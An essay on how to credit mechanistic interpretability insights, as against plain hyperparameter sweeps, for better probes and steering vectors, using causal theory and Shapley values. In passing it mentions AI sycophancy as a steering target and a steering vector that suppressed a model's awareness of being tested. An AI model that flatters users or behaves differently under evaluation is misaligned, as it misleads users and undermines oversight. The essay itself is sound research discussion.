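# Crediting mechanistic insight for better probes and steering vectors when a search might have found the same improvement

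## What are the simple tools, and how can insight or search improve them?

Probes and steering vectors are tools that use the internals of a large language model, an AI system that produces text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack, from numbers the model computes internally. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to those numbers to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make it flatter the user less. Both tools take few resources, and they are simple in that they don't require a full explanation of how the internals work.

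Probes and steering vectors are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The field's most demanding programme, ambitious interpretability, aims to reverse-engineer a network as fully as possible. Researchers have sometimes credited a better probe or steering vector to a mechanistic insight, meaning a finding about how a model represents or computes something internally, stated before the tool was scored or independently of its score. This credit is open to question because a simple tool has only a handful of options, so someone who knew nothing about the mechanism might have found the same tool by trying them all and keeping whichever scored best.

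### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, also known as transformer blocks. Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model used in many of the experiments, has 42 layers. Each layer reads the vectors, computes an update and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from the model's input to its output.

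An activation is the vector at one token position after one layer. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so a 200-token prompt produces 42 × 200 = 8,400 activations. Anyone who wants to read or change the model's state has to decide which ones to use.

The causal mask stops each position from using information from later tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen illustrate this with two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the model has received the same two words in both cases, so its activations there are the same and cannot show which kind of bar the sentence is about.

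Simple tools rely on the idea that many properties correspond to directions in the space of activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons. Averaging the activations over many texts about cats produces something like [0.8, 0, 0.35], and the line from zero to that point serves as the cat direction. Real activations have thousands of entries. Researchers still dispute how many concepts correspond to directions, but enough do for the tools to work.

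### Reading with a probe, writing with a steering vector

The standard probe is linear. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts that users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at a chosen layer, the basic version computes

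$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j .$$

The weights $w$ have one entry for each entry of the activation, so $w^{\top}x_j$ measures how far the activation at token $j$ points along the direction $w$. The probe averages this over the prompt, adds a constant $b$, and squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1. It flags the prompt if that number is above some threshold. Training finds the $w$ and $b$ that best reproduce the labels on a set of examples. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. The best probes of Kramár and colleagues did about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

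Steering vectors need even less machinery. The commonest recipe, the difference of means, starts from pairs of examples that share a prompt and differ in whether the response shows the behaviour. As Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, write it, with $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ for the two activations of pair $i$ at a chosen layer,

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v .$$

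The first formula is the mean activation with the property minus the mean activation without it. The second describes the intervention, in which the researcher replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs on a new prompt. The strength $\alpha$ is positive to push the model towards the behaviour and negative to push it away.

Subtracting the averages removes activity that the two sets of examples share. Suppose that texts with no cats average [0.2, 0, 0.35] on the three toy neurons. The third neuron is then equally active whatever the topic, so its entry in the difference, [0.6, 0, 0], is zero. The difference captures whatever separates the two sets, which may or may not be what the researcher had in mind.

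A direction that tracks a concept in a model's input can be a poor choice for steering its output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored thousands of directions in two Gemma models on how closely they tracked input words and how strongly they promoted particular output words. Few scored high on both. Directions in the first half of the layers mostly tracked the input, while those in the last third mostly drove the output. One direction in layer 8 responded reliably to the word "primary", but amplifying it either left the model's output unchanged or, at high strength, made the model write "school" repeatedly. Amplifying a direction for "hair" in layer 22 produced fluent sentences that mentioned hair. This is a mechanistic insight in the sense above, and it suggests looking for steering directions late in the network.

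### The choices a user has to make

Anyone building either tool faces the same five decisions, though they take different shapes.

| Choice | For a probe | For a steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Where to read the activations | Where to compute the vector and where to add it |
| Position | The last token, one particular token, or an average or maximum over all of them | Which tokens supply the two means, and which tokens receive the addition |
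| Target | The property that the labels mark | The behaviour in which the paired examples differ |
| Strength | None; the nearest thing is the threshold for a flag | The multiplier α |
| Form | Linear, a small neural network, or a weighted average that the probe learns | Difference of means, one direction from a learned dictionary, a block of layers at once |

A setting consists of one choice from each row. The search space is the set of settings someone is prepared to try, and a search is any procedure that tries settings and keeps the one with the best score. The simplest search is a sweep, which tries every value of an option.

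Researchers routinely choose the layer by sweeping. For its baseline, *Where to Steer* (2026) tries every layer for each behaviour and keeps the one with the strongest average effect. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) runs two sweeps, one to find the layer where a probe detects best and another to find the block of five neighbouring layers where steering has the largest effect. This is sensible because the best layers for probing and steering can differ. But a sweep can find only what is in its search space, so no sweep for a single fixed layer could have found the main proposal of *Where to Steer*, which is to pick a different layer for each input.

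The choice of token position is more open to argument, because no single token obviously represents a model's behaviour over a long answer. Hundia and colleagues tried three candidates and had a reason for each: the last token before the answer, which can reflect only what the model is about to do; the last token of the answer, which can draw on everything before it; and the average over the whole answer. For probes, Kramár and colleagues found that averaging fails on long prompts, because thousands of harmless tokens outweigh a short harmful passage. They used a maximum instead, an improvement that came from thinking about the probe's arithmetic and involved no discovery about Gemini's mechanisms. They also let AlphaEvolve, an automated search program, rewrite the probe's form, and it also found probes that beat the older designs.

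The choice of target is the easiest to overlook because it is implicit in the data. Hundia and colleagues first made their pairs by having another language model edit finished answers. The results suited their behaviours poorly, so they switched to telling the model to show a behaviour or its opposite. Such a decision is treated as fixed in every later step.

### One choice, settled two ways

In the earlier example of the two bars, a researcher might want a probe that distinguishes a bar that serves drinks from a metal bar. The researcher has a few hundred labelled sentences, all beginning with "The bar". The probe could read from any of 42 layers at any of the first five token positions, which gives 210 places to choose from.

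The sweep trains 210 probes and compares them on sentences not used in training. Every probe scores at chance at the first two positions. Scores rise at later positions, and the researcher keeps the best probe.

The causal mask rules out the first two positions, 84 of the 210 settings, before any training. That saves some work, but it is a fact about the architecture that anyone can look up. A mechanistic insight would narrow the choice further. If someone had traced the computation and found that this model settles the meaning of "bar" at the very next word, around layer 12, they would train only one probe. If the finding is right, the sweep would choose the same setting or one near it, and training 210 linear probes is quick. The insight may still be true and interesting, but its contribution to the tool is the difference between the outcomes with and without it, which here is a little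 computing time.

If every sentence about a pub in this example also happened to mention a time of day, the winning probe might detect times of day and still score excellently. Choosing another layer or position would not fix this, because the fault lies in the target, which the sweep never varied.

The sweep takes more work for steering, because each setting requires running the steered model and judging its behaviour. Hundia and colleagues steered three models of eight or nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about five behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for immediate reward. Their sweep covered 22 layers and five strengths, which required 110 steered runs for each behaviour and model. They chose the best setting on 50 validation questions and reported its held-out score on another 50, which were used neither to fit the tool nor to choose its setting. For the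 preference for immediate reward in Gemma-2-9B, the share of answers showing the behaviour rose from 0.24 without steering to 0.98 with the best setting.

They then tried a shortcut for choosing layers that needs no steered runs. For each layer, they measured how cleanly the training activations with and without the behaviour separate along the steering direction, dividing the gap between the two group means by the spread within the groups. Steering only at the layer with the cleanest separation took five runs and recovered a median of 83% of the full sweep's improvement. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and recovered 97%. In the Gemma case just mentioned, five runs found a setting as good as the best of 110. The shortcut did worst on hallucination, where in Gemma the top three layers reached 0.76 and the full sweep reached 0.96. Most of the other gaps are small enough to be noise,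 since a difference of 0.02 on 50 questions is one answer.

It is hard to say whether this shortcut counts as insight or search. The claim that clean separation marks a good layer for steering is a finding about representations, so it is something like an insight. In use, though, the shortcut is a search that scores every layer and keeps the highest, which takes less compute than the full sweep. The full sweep also relied on prior knowledge. It covered only layers 10 to 31 because earlier work had found the others hard to steer from, which left 20 of Gemma's 42 layers untried. Real projects often mix insight and search like this, which is one reason credit is difficult to assign afterwards.

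### The dispute over ambitious interpretability

In December 2025, researchers began arguing openly about how much understanding is worth when simple tools already work. On the 1st, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced that their team had dropped complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. They recommend picking a measurable task that stands in for a long-term safety goal and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing, or reading the model's written reasoning. They suggest more elaborate methods only when those fail. They argue that ambitious work should be judged like everything else, "via empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

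The phrase about approximation error refers to the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognisable concept. The team spent much of 2024 reducing the error, meaning the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce, and in hindsight could not say how a lower error was useful. They learned more from trying tasks. For example, they had predicted that a probe built on such a dictionary would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly did not. They also point out that when Anthropic wanted to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, the best method was a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They still value sparse autoencoders for discovering things that nobody had thought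 to look for.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied four days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao first argues that examining the mechanism can distinguish hypotheses that outward behaviour cannot, much as a debugger immediately shows a programmer what dozens of print statements reveal only partially. Gao's second argument is that people who know why a fix works are more likely to know when it will stop working, whereas someone who toggles likely-sounding options until the software runs has no such warning. That is a fair description of a sweep. Gao's objection would therefore apply even if the sweep found exactly the same setting as the insight did, because the sweep gives no reason to expect the setting to last.

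A commenter under the post objected that full understanding of such a detailed system is probably unattainable, and that if the goal is only partial understanding, it is unclear how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one. Gao's evidence of progress is that explanations have become simpler. In a 2022 study, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while newer work on specially trained models explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is real progress, but it isn't direct evidence that any probe has improved.

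David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, defended a third position. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to the glassmakers of Murano, who by around 1600 had turned a decorative craft into the useful business of making spectacles. In 1609 Galileo built a telescope from Murano lenses, impressed the Venetian Senate by spotting distant ships, and then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see. A reader objected that this wasn't idle curiosity, since Galileo had worked on the great questions of astronomy for years, and Bau agreed and revised the text. Bau thinks the field should ask what thinking and meaning are, now that there is a second example of intelligence to study. This defense of interpretability doesn't depend on better probes, and it doesn't support claims that insight produced them.

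None of the three posts measures what a search would have found. Gao argues from analogy, and Bau argues from history. Google DeepMind comes closest by insisting on baselines, but these are usually simpler methods, and beating one does not show that a wider sweep of the same method would have missed the improvement.

The camps' positions have shifted since then. Lindsey (2026) reported in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team, long committed to understanding networks fully, now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In the other direction, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in the autumn that most individual neurons in current language models have one main function that people can recognise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, called this an important update but thought the talk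 of interpretability being nearly solved went too far.

At least one benchmark, *AxBench* (2025) by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compares elaborate tools directly with simple ones. It scored steering methods from 0 to 2 and found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, sparse autoencoders scored 0.191, a difference of means scored 0.322, and simply prompting the model scored 1.075. Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had picked the wrong autoencoder directions, and they reached 0.546 by keeping only those with a strong effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled the directions with the help of human-tagged forum posts and came close to LoRA, a light form of retraining, but still scored below prompting.

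Insight contributed to the first reply, since the distinction between input and output directions suggested the filter, but the filter accounts for only part of the improvement over the benchmark's figures. Without the filter, the sparse autoencoders of Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, where the benchmark had reported 0.140. The filter raised the layer 31 score to 0.470. About three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 was therefore present without the filter, compared with under a third at layer 20.

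## What would it mean for the insight to have made the difference?

Arad and colleagues could switch their filter off and see how far the score fell. A team can't do the same with a finding, because knowing it shapes everything the team does afterwards. Once a team knows that its model settles the meaning of "bar" at the next word, any claim that this insight made the difference depends on a guess about what the team would have done without it, and the same is true of every other insight.

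In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge its work by what people can do with it. They call work actionable if it produces insights that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as a safer model. They build the guess into their definition of actions, which are decisions that people make in response to an insight and that "would not have been taken otherwise". If a team trains its probe at layer 12 because of a finding about "bar", the decision counts as an action only if the team would have chosen differently without the finding.

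"Otherwise" could refer to the same team working to the same deadline without the insight. If they had no plans to sweep the layers and would have used the last one out of habit, the insight changed their decision. "Otherwise" could also refer to the whole field without the insight. Many groups train probes, and if one of them would have swept the layers that month and published the result, the field would have lost nothing. Or it could refer to the field a year later, by which time someone would probably have tried every layer, even if nobody was doing so in the month of the discovery. A researcher describing a project naturally thinks of the team, while a sceptic who objects that anyone could have found the setting with a sweep is thinking of the field, so both can be right.

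The argument over sparse autoencoders on AxBench has this structure. At layer 20, Arad and colleagues' result depended heavily on the filter. But Jørgensen and Hansen also beat the benchmark's scores, by relabelling the directions. If they would have done that work anyway, the field would still have learned that the benchmark had underestimated sparse autoencoders, even without the filter.

Another gap in the definition is that it covers decisions but not results. An insight might lead a team to move a probe from layer 14 to layer 12 without changing its score. Orgad and colleagues partly address this by asking researchers for evidence that the action works and for comparisons with standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. They describe actionability as the extra leverage an interpretability method gives over simpler methods that need no deep understanding of the mechanism. That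 is a good test of whether to use steering at all, but it doesn't settle whether an insight deserves credit for a better steering vector. An insight could account for all of the vector's improvement even if prompting still works better, and a vector that beats prompting might be one that a sweep would also have found.

### Five claims of credit

Someone who says that an insight "led to" a better tool may be making any of five claims.

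| Claim | Meaning | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The team reached the improvement by reasoning from the insight | Records showing that the team had the setting first and explained it later |
| Necessity | Nobody would have found the improvement without the insight | A search that finds it |
| Sooner | The improvement would have come anyway, but later | A search that would have finished by the same date |
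| Cheaper | Reaching the same score without the insight takes more compute, data or labour | A search that costs less than the insight and its use together |
| More reliable | The tool, or its users' judgement of when to trust it, holds up better in new conditions | Equal performance on new data and new models |

The source claim is about history, so records can settle it. Orgad and colleagues make such a claim when they write that findings from interpretability inspired representation fine-tuning, a way of adapting a model by editing its activations. That claim can be true even if engineers would have found the method by trial and error. The main danger is hindsight, because a researcher who sees that layer 12 performed best in a sweep can usually think of a reason why it should have.

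Necessity is a much stronger claim, and it can hold when the source claim fails. Suppose a finding about some unrelated mechanism persuades a funder to keep a team going, and the team then finds a better probe by sweeping. The probe would not exist without the finding, but nobody reasoned from the finding to the probe. People who credit mechanistic insight with a better tool usually mean that someone used the content of the insight to arrive at the tool, so they need a source claim as well as any other claim they make.

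A method that needs less computing is often faster too, but not always. A team with 210 machines can train the 210 probes of the "bar" example all at once, which makes the sweep quick but doesn't reduce the total computing. A mechanism that takes a year to work out may save a lot of computing on every later probe, even though a sweep would have finished long before.

Gao's argument about knowing why a fix works is about reliability. If insight and search end at the same setting and fit the same data, the two tools are identical and will fail on the same inputs. The explanation can then help a team only by letting it predict those failures. If the two routes end at different settings, the tools themselves may also differ in how well they handle unfamiliar data, which researchers can measure directly.

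### A measure of but-for credit

But-for credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the insight. For a tool with a score, one can write it as

$$C(b) = V_I(b) - V_S(b).$$

$V_I(b)$ is the expected held-out score of a team that uses the insight and has a budget $b$ of compute, labelled data and researcher time. $V_S(b)$ is the expected held-out score of a team with the same budget that relies on search alone. The scores are expectations because a search can be lucky or unlucky, so $V_S(b)$ averages over all the searches the team might have run, including those that miss the good setting.

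The budget should include the effort spent obtaining the insight. If that effort is $k$, the first team has only $b - k$ left for building the tool. For a published insight, $k$ is only the time it takes to read and understand the paper. If one insight serves many tools, each tool's budget should include only a share of $k$.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a team takes 20 days to work out a mechanism, then one more day to use that understanding to build a probe that scores 82. A team that only searches reaches 70 after one day, 80 after ten and 82 after 25. Until a team has either searched or finished studying the mechanism, it has a default probe that scores 65.

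| Budget | But-for credit if the insight is free | But-for credit if the team must first obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 82 − 70 = 12 | 65 − 70 = −5 |
| 10 days | 82 − 80 = 2 | 65 − 80 = −15 |
| 25 days | 82 − 82 = 0 | 82 − 82 = 0 |

The credit for the same true insight ranges from 12 points to minus 15, depending on the search budget and how we count the work of finding the insight. Anyone who quotes a single figure has chosen both, whether or not they say so.

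When $V_I$ and $V_S$ are plotted against the budget, but-for credit is the vertical gap between the curves. The horizontal gap is how much the insight reduced the budget needed to reach a given score. In the example, reaching 82 takes 25 days by search and 21 by insight, or one day by insight if somebody else has already done the study. The insight was necessary for that score only if the search curve never reaches 82 at any budget. Testing reliability requires redrawing both curves with scores from data unlike any that either team used. The sooner claim requires calendar dates on the horizontal axis, and the graph cannot show the source claim.

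The measure also depends on whether the insight is compared with one team's search or the whole field's. For one team, $V_S$ is the score it could expect from its own search. For the field, $V_S$ is the expected score of the best search anyone would have run, which is at least as high, so an insight tends to get less credit when the comparison is with the field.

An insight can deserve negative credit even if it took no effort to obtain. People act on what they believe, so a false or misapplied finding may lead them to search in the wrong place, even though a team that can ignore an insight should not expect to do worse for having it. This may have happened when Hundia and colleagues left some layers out of their sweep of Gemma. Skipping those layers saved nearly half the runs, but if one of them was the best, it also lowered the score.

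### When a search was already waiting

The idea behind but-for credit goes back at least to 1748, when David Hume wrote that a cause is an event without which its effect would never have existed. English courts still ask whether a claimant would have suffered the damage "but for" the defendant's negligence. The philosopher David Lewis developed the idea into a detailed theory in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the theory's development over the following decades. Many of its problems came from cases with a backup cause.

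In a standard example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him. B sees A pull the trigger and doesn't shoot, but would have if A had not. The death does not depend on A, because the dictator would have died anyway, but A plainly killed him. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In overdetermination, no cause pre-empts another, as when several bullets strike the victim at once.

A research team can easily end up in A's position. Suppose the team plans to sweep all the layers on Monday. On Friday a colleague works out from the mechanism that layer 12 is the right place for the probe. The probe does well there, so the team cancels the sweep, which would also have found layer 12. Under a but-for test, the insight gets no credit beyond the computing it saved. But concluding that the insight had nothing to do with the better probe would be the same mistake as acquitting A.

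Lewis's first solution was to look for a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before. The colleague's email on Friday depends on the insight. Once the team has read the email and cancelled the sweep, the better probe depends on the email. So a chain connects the insight to the probe, but no such chain connects the plan to run a sweep to the probe.

This works only if something stops the backup early. In an example by Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through where the bottle had been. Billy's rock is on course the whole time, so the breaking never comes to depend on Suzy's throw. The equivalent in research is a second laboratory whose sweep is already running and returns layer 12 the following Tuesday.

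In 2000 Lewis proposed that a cause is something that influences whether, when and how its effect happens. If Suzy had thrown a little sooner or used a lighter rock, the bottle would have broken differently, whereas small changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. Similarly, a slightly different insight would have led the team to a different layer on Friday, whereas small changes to the other laboratory's sweep would not have affected Friday's probe.

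Critics replied that influence is too easy to find. In Jonathan Bennett's example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. The example suggests that when an insight only made an improvement come sooner, it clearly deserves credit for the timing, but crediting it with the improvement itself takes a further argument.

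Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, take a different approach and write the story as equations. For the cancelled sweep, let $I = 1$ if the colleague has the insight, $P = 1$ if the team plans a sweep, $R = 1$ if the sweep runs, and $F = 1$ if the team finds the good setting. Then

$$R = P\,(1 - I), \qquad F = \max(I, R).$$

The team runs the sweep if it planned one and has no insight, and it finds the setting if it has the insight or runs the sweep. In the actual story, the team planned the sweep ($P = 1$) but had the insight ($I = 1$), so it found the setting ($F = 1$) without running the sweep ($R = 0$). Without the insight ($I = 0$), the team would have run the sweep ($R = 1$) and still found the setting ($F = 1$), so by the simple but-for test, finding the setting did not depend on the insight.

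Halpern and Pearl allow a more generous test. We may hold other variables fixed and check whether the outcome then depends on the suspected cause, provided that doing so does not disturb the process by which the cause produced the outcome. If we hold $R$ at its actual value of 0, removing the insight gives $F = 0$, so the insight is an actual cause. The plan to sweep fails the test. The outcome depends on the plan only if we suppose that $I = 0$, but the definition also requires that the outcome still occur when we return the steps between the plan and the outcome to their actual values. The sweep never ran, so $R$ returns to 0, which gives $F = 0$.

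Which events count as causes depends on which variables the model contains. If we leave out $R$ and write $F = \max(I, P)$, the insight and the plan play symmetrical roles, so both count as causes. Chockler and Halpern show the same thing with the rocks in *Responsibility and Blame*, where Billy counts as a cause until the model has separate variables for each rock hitting the bottle. Halpern and Pearl think this is an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model describes the case better. A plan in someone's notebook proves very little, so a historian deciding what led to a better probe needs to know whether the search actually ran and what it returned.

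*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts Halpern's later version of the definition, in which one may hold other variables only at the values they actually took. This doesn't affect the cancelled sweep, because $R$ really was 0, but it matters if two laboratories publish the layer 12 result on the same day, one from an insight and the other from a sweep. Under the original definition, one may suppose that the other laboratory found nothing, so each counts as a cause. Under the later version, the other laboratory's result stays in place, so the discovery depends on neither laboratory alone. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about such ties and that nobody should use them to test a theory.

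Philosophers still disagree, and Robert Northcott has argued that pre-emption gives no reason to stop identifying causation with counterfactual dependence. For credit in interpretability, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because the two sides are answering different practical questions. A funder deciding whether to pay for the next study of a mechanism should care a lot about whether a search would find the same improvement anyway, since that determines what the money will buy. Someone writing the history of the last improvement should care about what people actually did. It is misleading to use the but-for test to rewrite that history, or to use the history to justify the next grant.

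### Sharing out the improvement

Many projects use insight and search together, which raises the question of how to divide credit for the result between them. Suppose a probe scores 70 with neither, 80 with the insight alone, 80 with a search alone and 82 with both, a total gain of 12 points.

The insight's but-for credit is what the team would lose by giving it up while keeping the search, which is 82 − 80 = 2 points. The search also gets 2 points, by the same subtraction. The other 8 of the 12 points are overdetermined. Either method could have supplied them, so neither gets credit for them.

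The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, divides up the whole gain. One lets the contributors arrive in every possible order, notes how much each adds on arrival, and takes the average. If the insight arrives first it raises the score from 70 to 80, and if it arrives second it raises it from 80 to 82. Its Shapley value is therefore

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}(80 - 70) + \tfrac{1}{2}(82 - 80) = 6.$$

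The search also gets 6, and the shares add up to 12.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommended this method to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money. He defined a person's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with that person minus its value without them, and argued that this gives strange results, such as double counting, when several people contribute. If an insight identifies the right target, a search then finds the right layer for it, and neither is any use without the other, this definition credits each with the whole improvement.

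| Case | Neither | Insight alone | Search alone | Both | But-for credit of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other | 70 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 2 | 6 |
| Each needs the other | 70 | 70 | 70 | 82 | 12 | 6 |

When two contributions each need the other to produce a 12-point gain, each can be credited with all 12 points, which makes a total of 24. Shapley values always add up to the actual gain, and *Shapley values an introductory example* gives this as their most important advantage.

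The table also shows a weakness of the Shapley value, which is 6 in both rows even though a search could have replaced the insight almost entirely in one and would have found no improvement in the other. Reporting only the Shapley value averages away this difference, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Using Shapley values can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a manager can pay for either the insight in the first row or another project, which would add 4 points to a tool that nobody else is going to improve. The search will go ahead either way, so the insight would add only 2 points and the manager should choose the other project. Comparing the insight's Shapley value of 6 with 4 gives the wrong answer. Treating the search as given fixes this, but then the insight's Shapley value is 2 and the calculation is the same as the but-for test.

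So 2 points is what we would lose without the insight, given that we are going to search, and this is the relevant figure for a decision. The insight's fair share is 6 points, which is the relevant figure for something like splitting a prize. For a team that cannot search, the insight adds 10 points. All of these figures assume equal budgets. If the team that used both methods also spent twice as much, some of its last 2 points may have come from the extra spending.

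Chockler and Halpern offer a third measure, the degree of responsibility. It equals $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the outcome depend on the cause. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. Suppose that one laboratory finds the good layer through an insight and five others find it by sweeping on the same day. The insight also has a responsibility of 1/6, because one would have to remove all five sweeps before the discovery depended on it.

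This measure is useful for counting backups, but it doesn't measure how many points the improvement was worth. The shares also don't add up to one, since eleven voters with 1/6 each make 11/6. And the measure inherits the sensitivity to modelling. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy none, but *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds that Suzy's figure depends on which alternative situations the model allows. An insight that pre-empted one sweep gets 1/2 if one has to suppose that the team never planned the sweep, but 1 if one may suppose that the team planned it, had no insight, and for some reason never ran it.

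### Does the search itself depend on earlier insight?

A defender of mechanistic work can object that all these comparisons give search too much credit. A sweep over layers and positions takes little compute only because somebody already knew that a property may correspond to a direction, and that the residual stream is a good place to look for it. On this view, earlier insight defined the search space, so interpretability deserves some of the credit even when the search does better. The strength of the objection depends on where the components of a modern sweep came from.

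The linear probe came from outside reverse-engineering. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio popularized the term in 2016, when they trained linear classifiers on the layers of image-recognition networks to see how easily the classes could be separated at each depth. Their method doesn't require knowing how a layer computes its output, and they used it to sweep over layers before the first transformer existed.

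Vector arithmetic on representations is older still. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that subtracting a network's vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". A difference-of-means steering vector relies on the same kind of arithmetic. It is fair to call this finding a mechanistic insight in the broad sense, since it concerns how a network represents things. But Mikolov's group found it by testing the vectors on analogy questions, without examining the network's internal computations.

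The logit lens is a harder case. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist took activations from the middle layers of GPT-2 and passed them straight to the model's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. This gave a readable guess at the next word for every layer, and the guesses tended to approach the final answer gradually. The blogger looked inside the model and learned something about how its predictions develop, but inspecting intermediate states falls well short of reverse-engineering the computation that produced them.

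The view of a transformer's components as reading from and writing to a shared residual stream comes from reverse-engineering. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) credits it to a 2021 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who worked out the mathematics of very small transformers. But the connections that create the stream are older. Engineers introduced them in 2015 to train deeper image networks, and the transformer's designers adopted them.

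The objection is weak for probes, because Alain and Bengio were using linear classifiers to compare layers five years before anyone described the residual stream in Elhage's terms. It is stronger for steering, because the residual-stream view explains why later layers can still use a vector added in the middle of a network. That explanation may well have encouraged people to try steering, though the arithmetic was already a reason to.

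Even where the objection is right, it supports crediting old insights, while the dispute is usually about a new one. Suppose we add the inherited tools to the Shapley example as a third contributor, and that without them every score would be 50, the score from guessing. The total gain is now 32 points. Averaging over all six orders of arrival gives the inherited tools 27⅓ points, and the new insight and the search 2⅓ each. The new insight's Shapley value was 6 before the tools were added, and its but-for credit is still 2. The objection supports crediting interpretability as a field only to the extent that the inherited tools came from interpretability, and it doesn't support giving the new insight any more credit.

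Insight may define what a search covers, but the evidence for many insights also comes from searches. Researchers often locate a mechanism by overwriting a model's activations at one layer and position after another and recording how the output changes, which is itself a sweep.

The objection does establish that a fair comparison should use the search space a competent team would have listed the day before the insight appeared. If an insight leads everyone to add an unusual option to their sweeps, later sweeps will find it easily. Those sweeps are using the insight, so their success is no evidence that a search could have found the option without it.

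### What citations and surveys can show

If inheritance matters this much, we might be able to measure it from citations and from researchers' own accounts of what influenced them. Mosbach and colleagues used both. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around everything published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, and surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners. They studied interpretability and analysis broadly, including any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside, so mechanistic insight is only part of what they covered.

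The citations show that interpretability and analysis research has considerable influence. A random paper in the area from the 2023 conferences had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper, and most citations to the area came from papers outside it. Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 outside papers that were automatically labelled as highly influenced by one of the area's ten most cited works, and more than a third proposed new methods. But only 22 of the 50 most cited papers outside the area were labelled as highly influenced by any interpretability or analysis paper. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the most influential work acknowledges findings from the area but probably isn't driven by them.

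Orgad and colleagues take this study as evidence that the area's influence is mostly conceptual, since in most citations researchers do not credit it with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Mosbach and colleagues give more weight to the new methods, which they present as counterexamples to the claim that such research never improves models. The data are consistent with both readings, because papers cite the leading works in the area most often as background and next most often for their methods.

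Neither reading is evidence about whether the insight was necessary. A citation is evidence for the source claim, because it records what the authors drew on, or at least what they wanted to acknowledge. The team that cancelled its sweep would rightly cite the insight, but its paper would not mention the search it had planned to start on Monday. Citations can also miss influence. People use ideas such as the residual stream without citing anyone, and the typical respondent who worked outside the area reported sometimes using its concepts. Some of the influence that citations do record has nothing to do with mechanisms. For example, several of the new methods for reducing bias drew on datasets that measure stereotypes.

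The survey came closer to the question. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the last five years of progress in language processing would have been impossible without findings from interpretability and analysis, and separately that progress would have been slower. These statements correspond to the necessity claim and the sooner claim. Most respondents thought progress would have been slower but still possible. But they had to imagine how the field would have developed without those findings. "Progress" was also deliberately left undefined, and 41% of the respondents were PhD students.

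Respondents who worked in the area, read a lot of its research or often used its concepts all rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these people may be better informed. They also suggest that insiders may judge the area by its average paper, while outsiders know only the famous ones.

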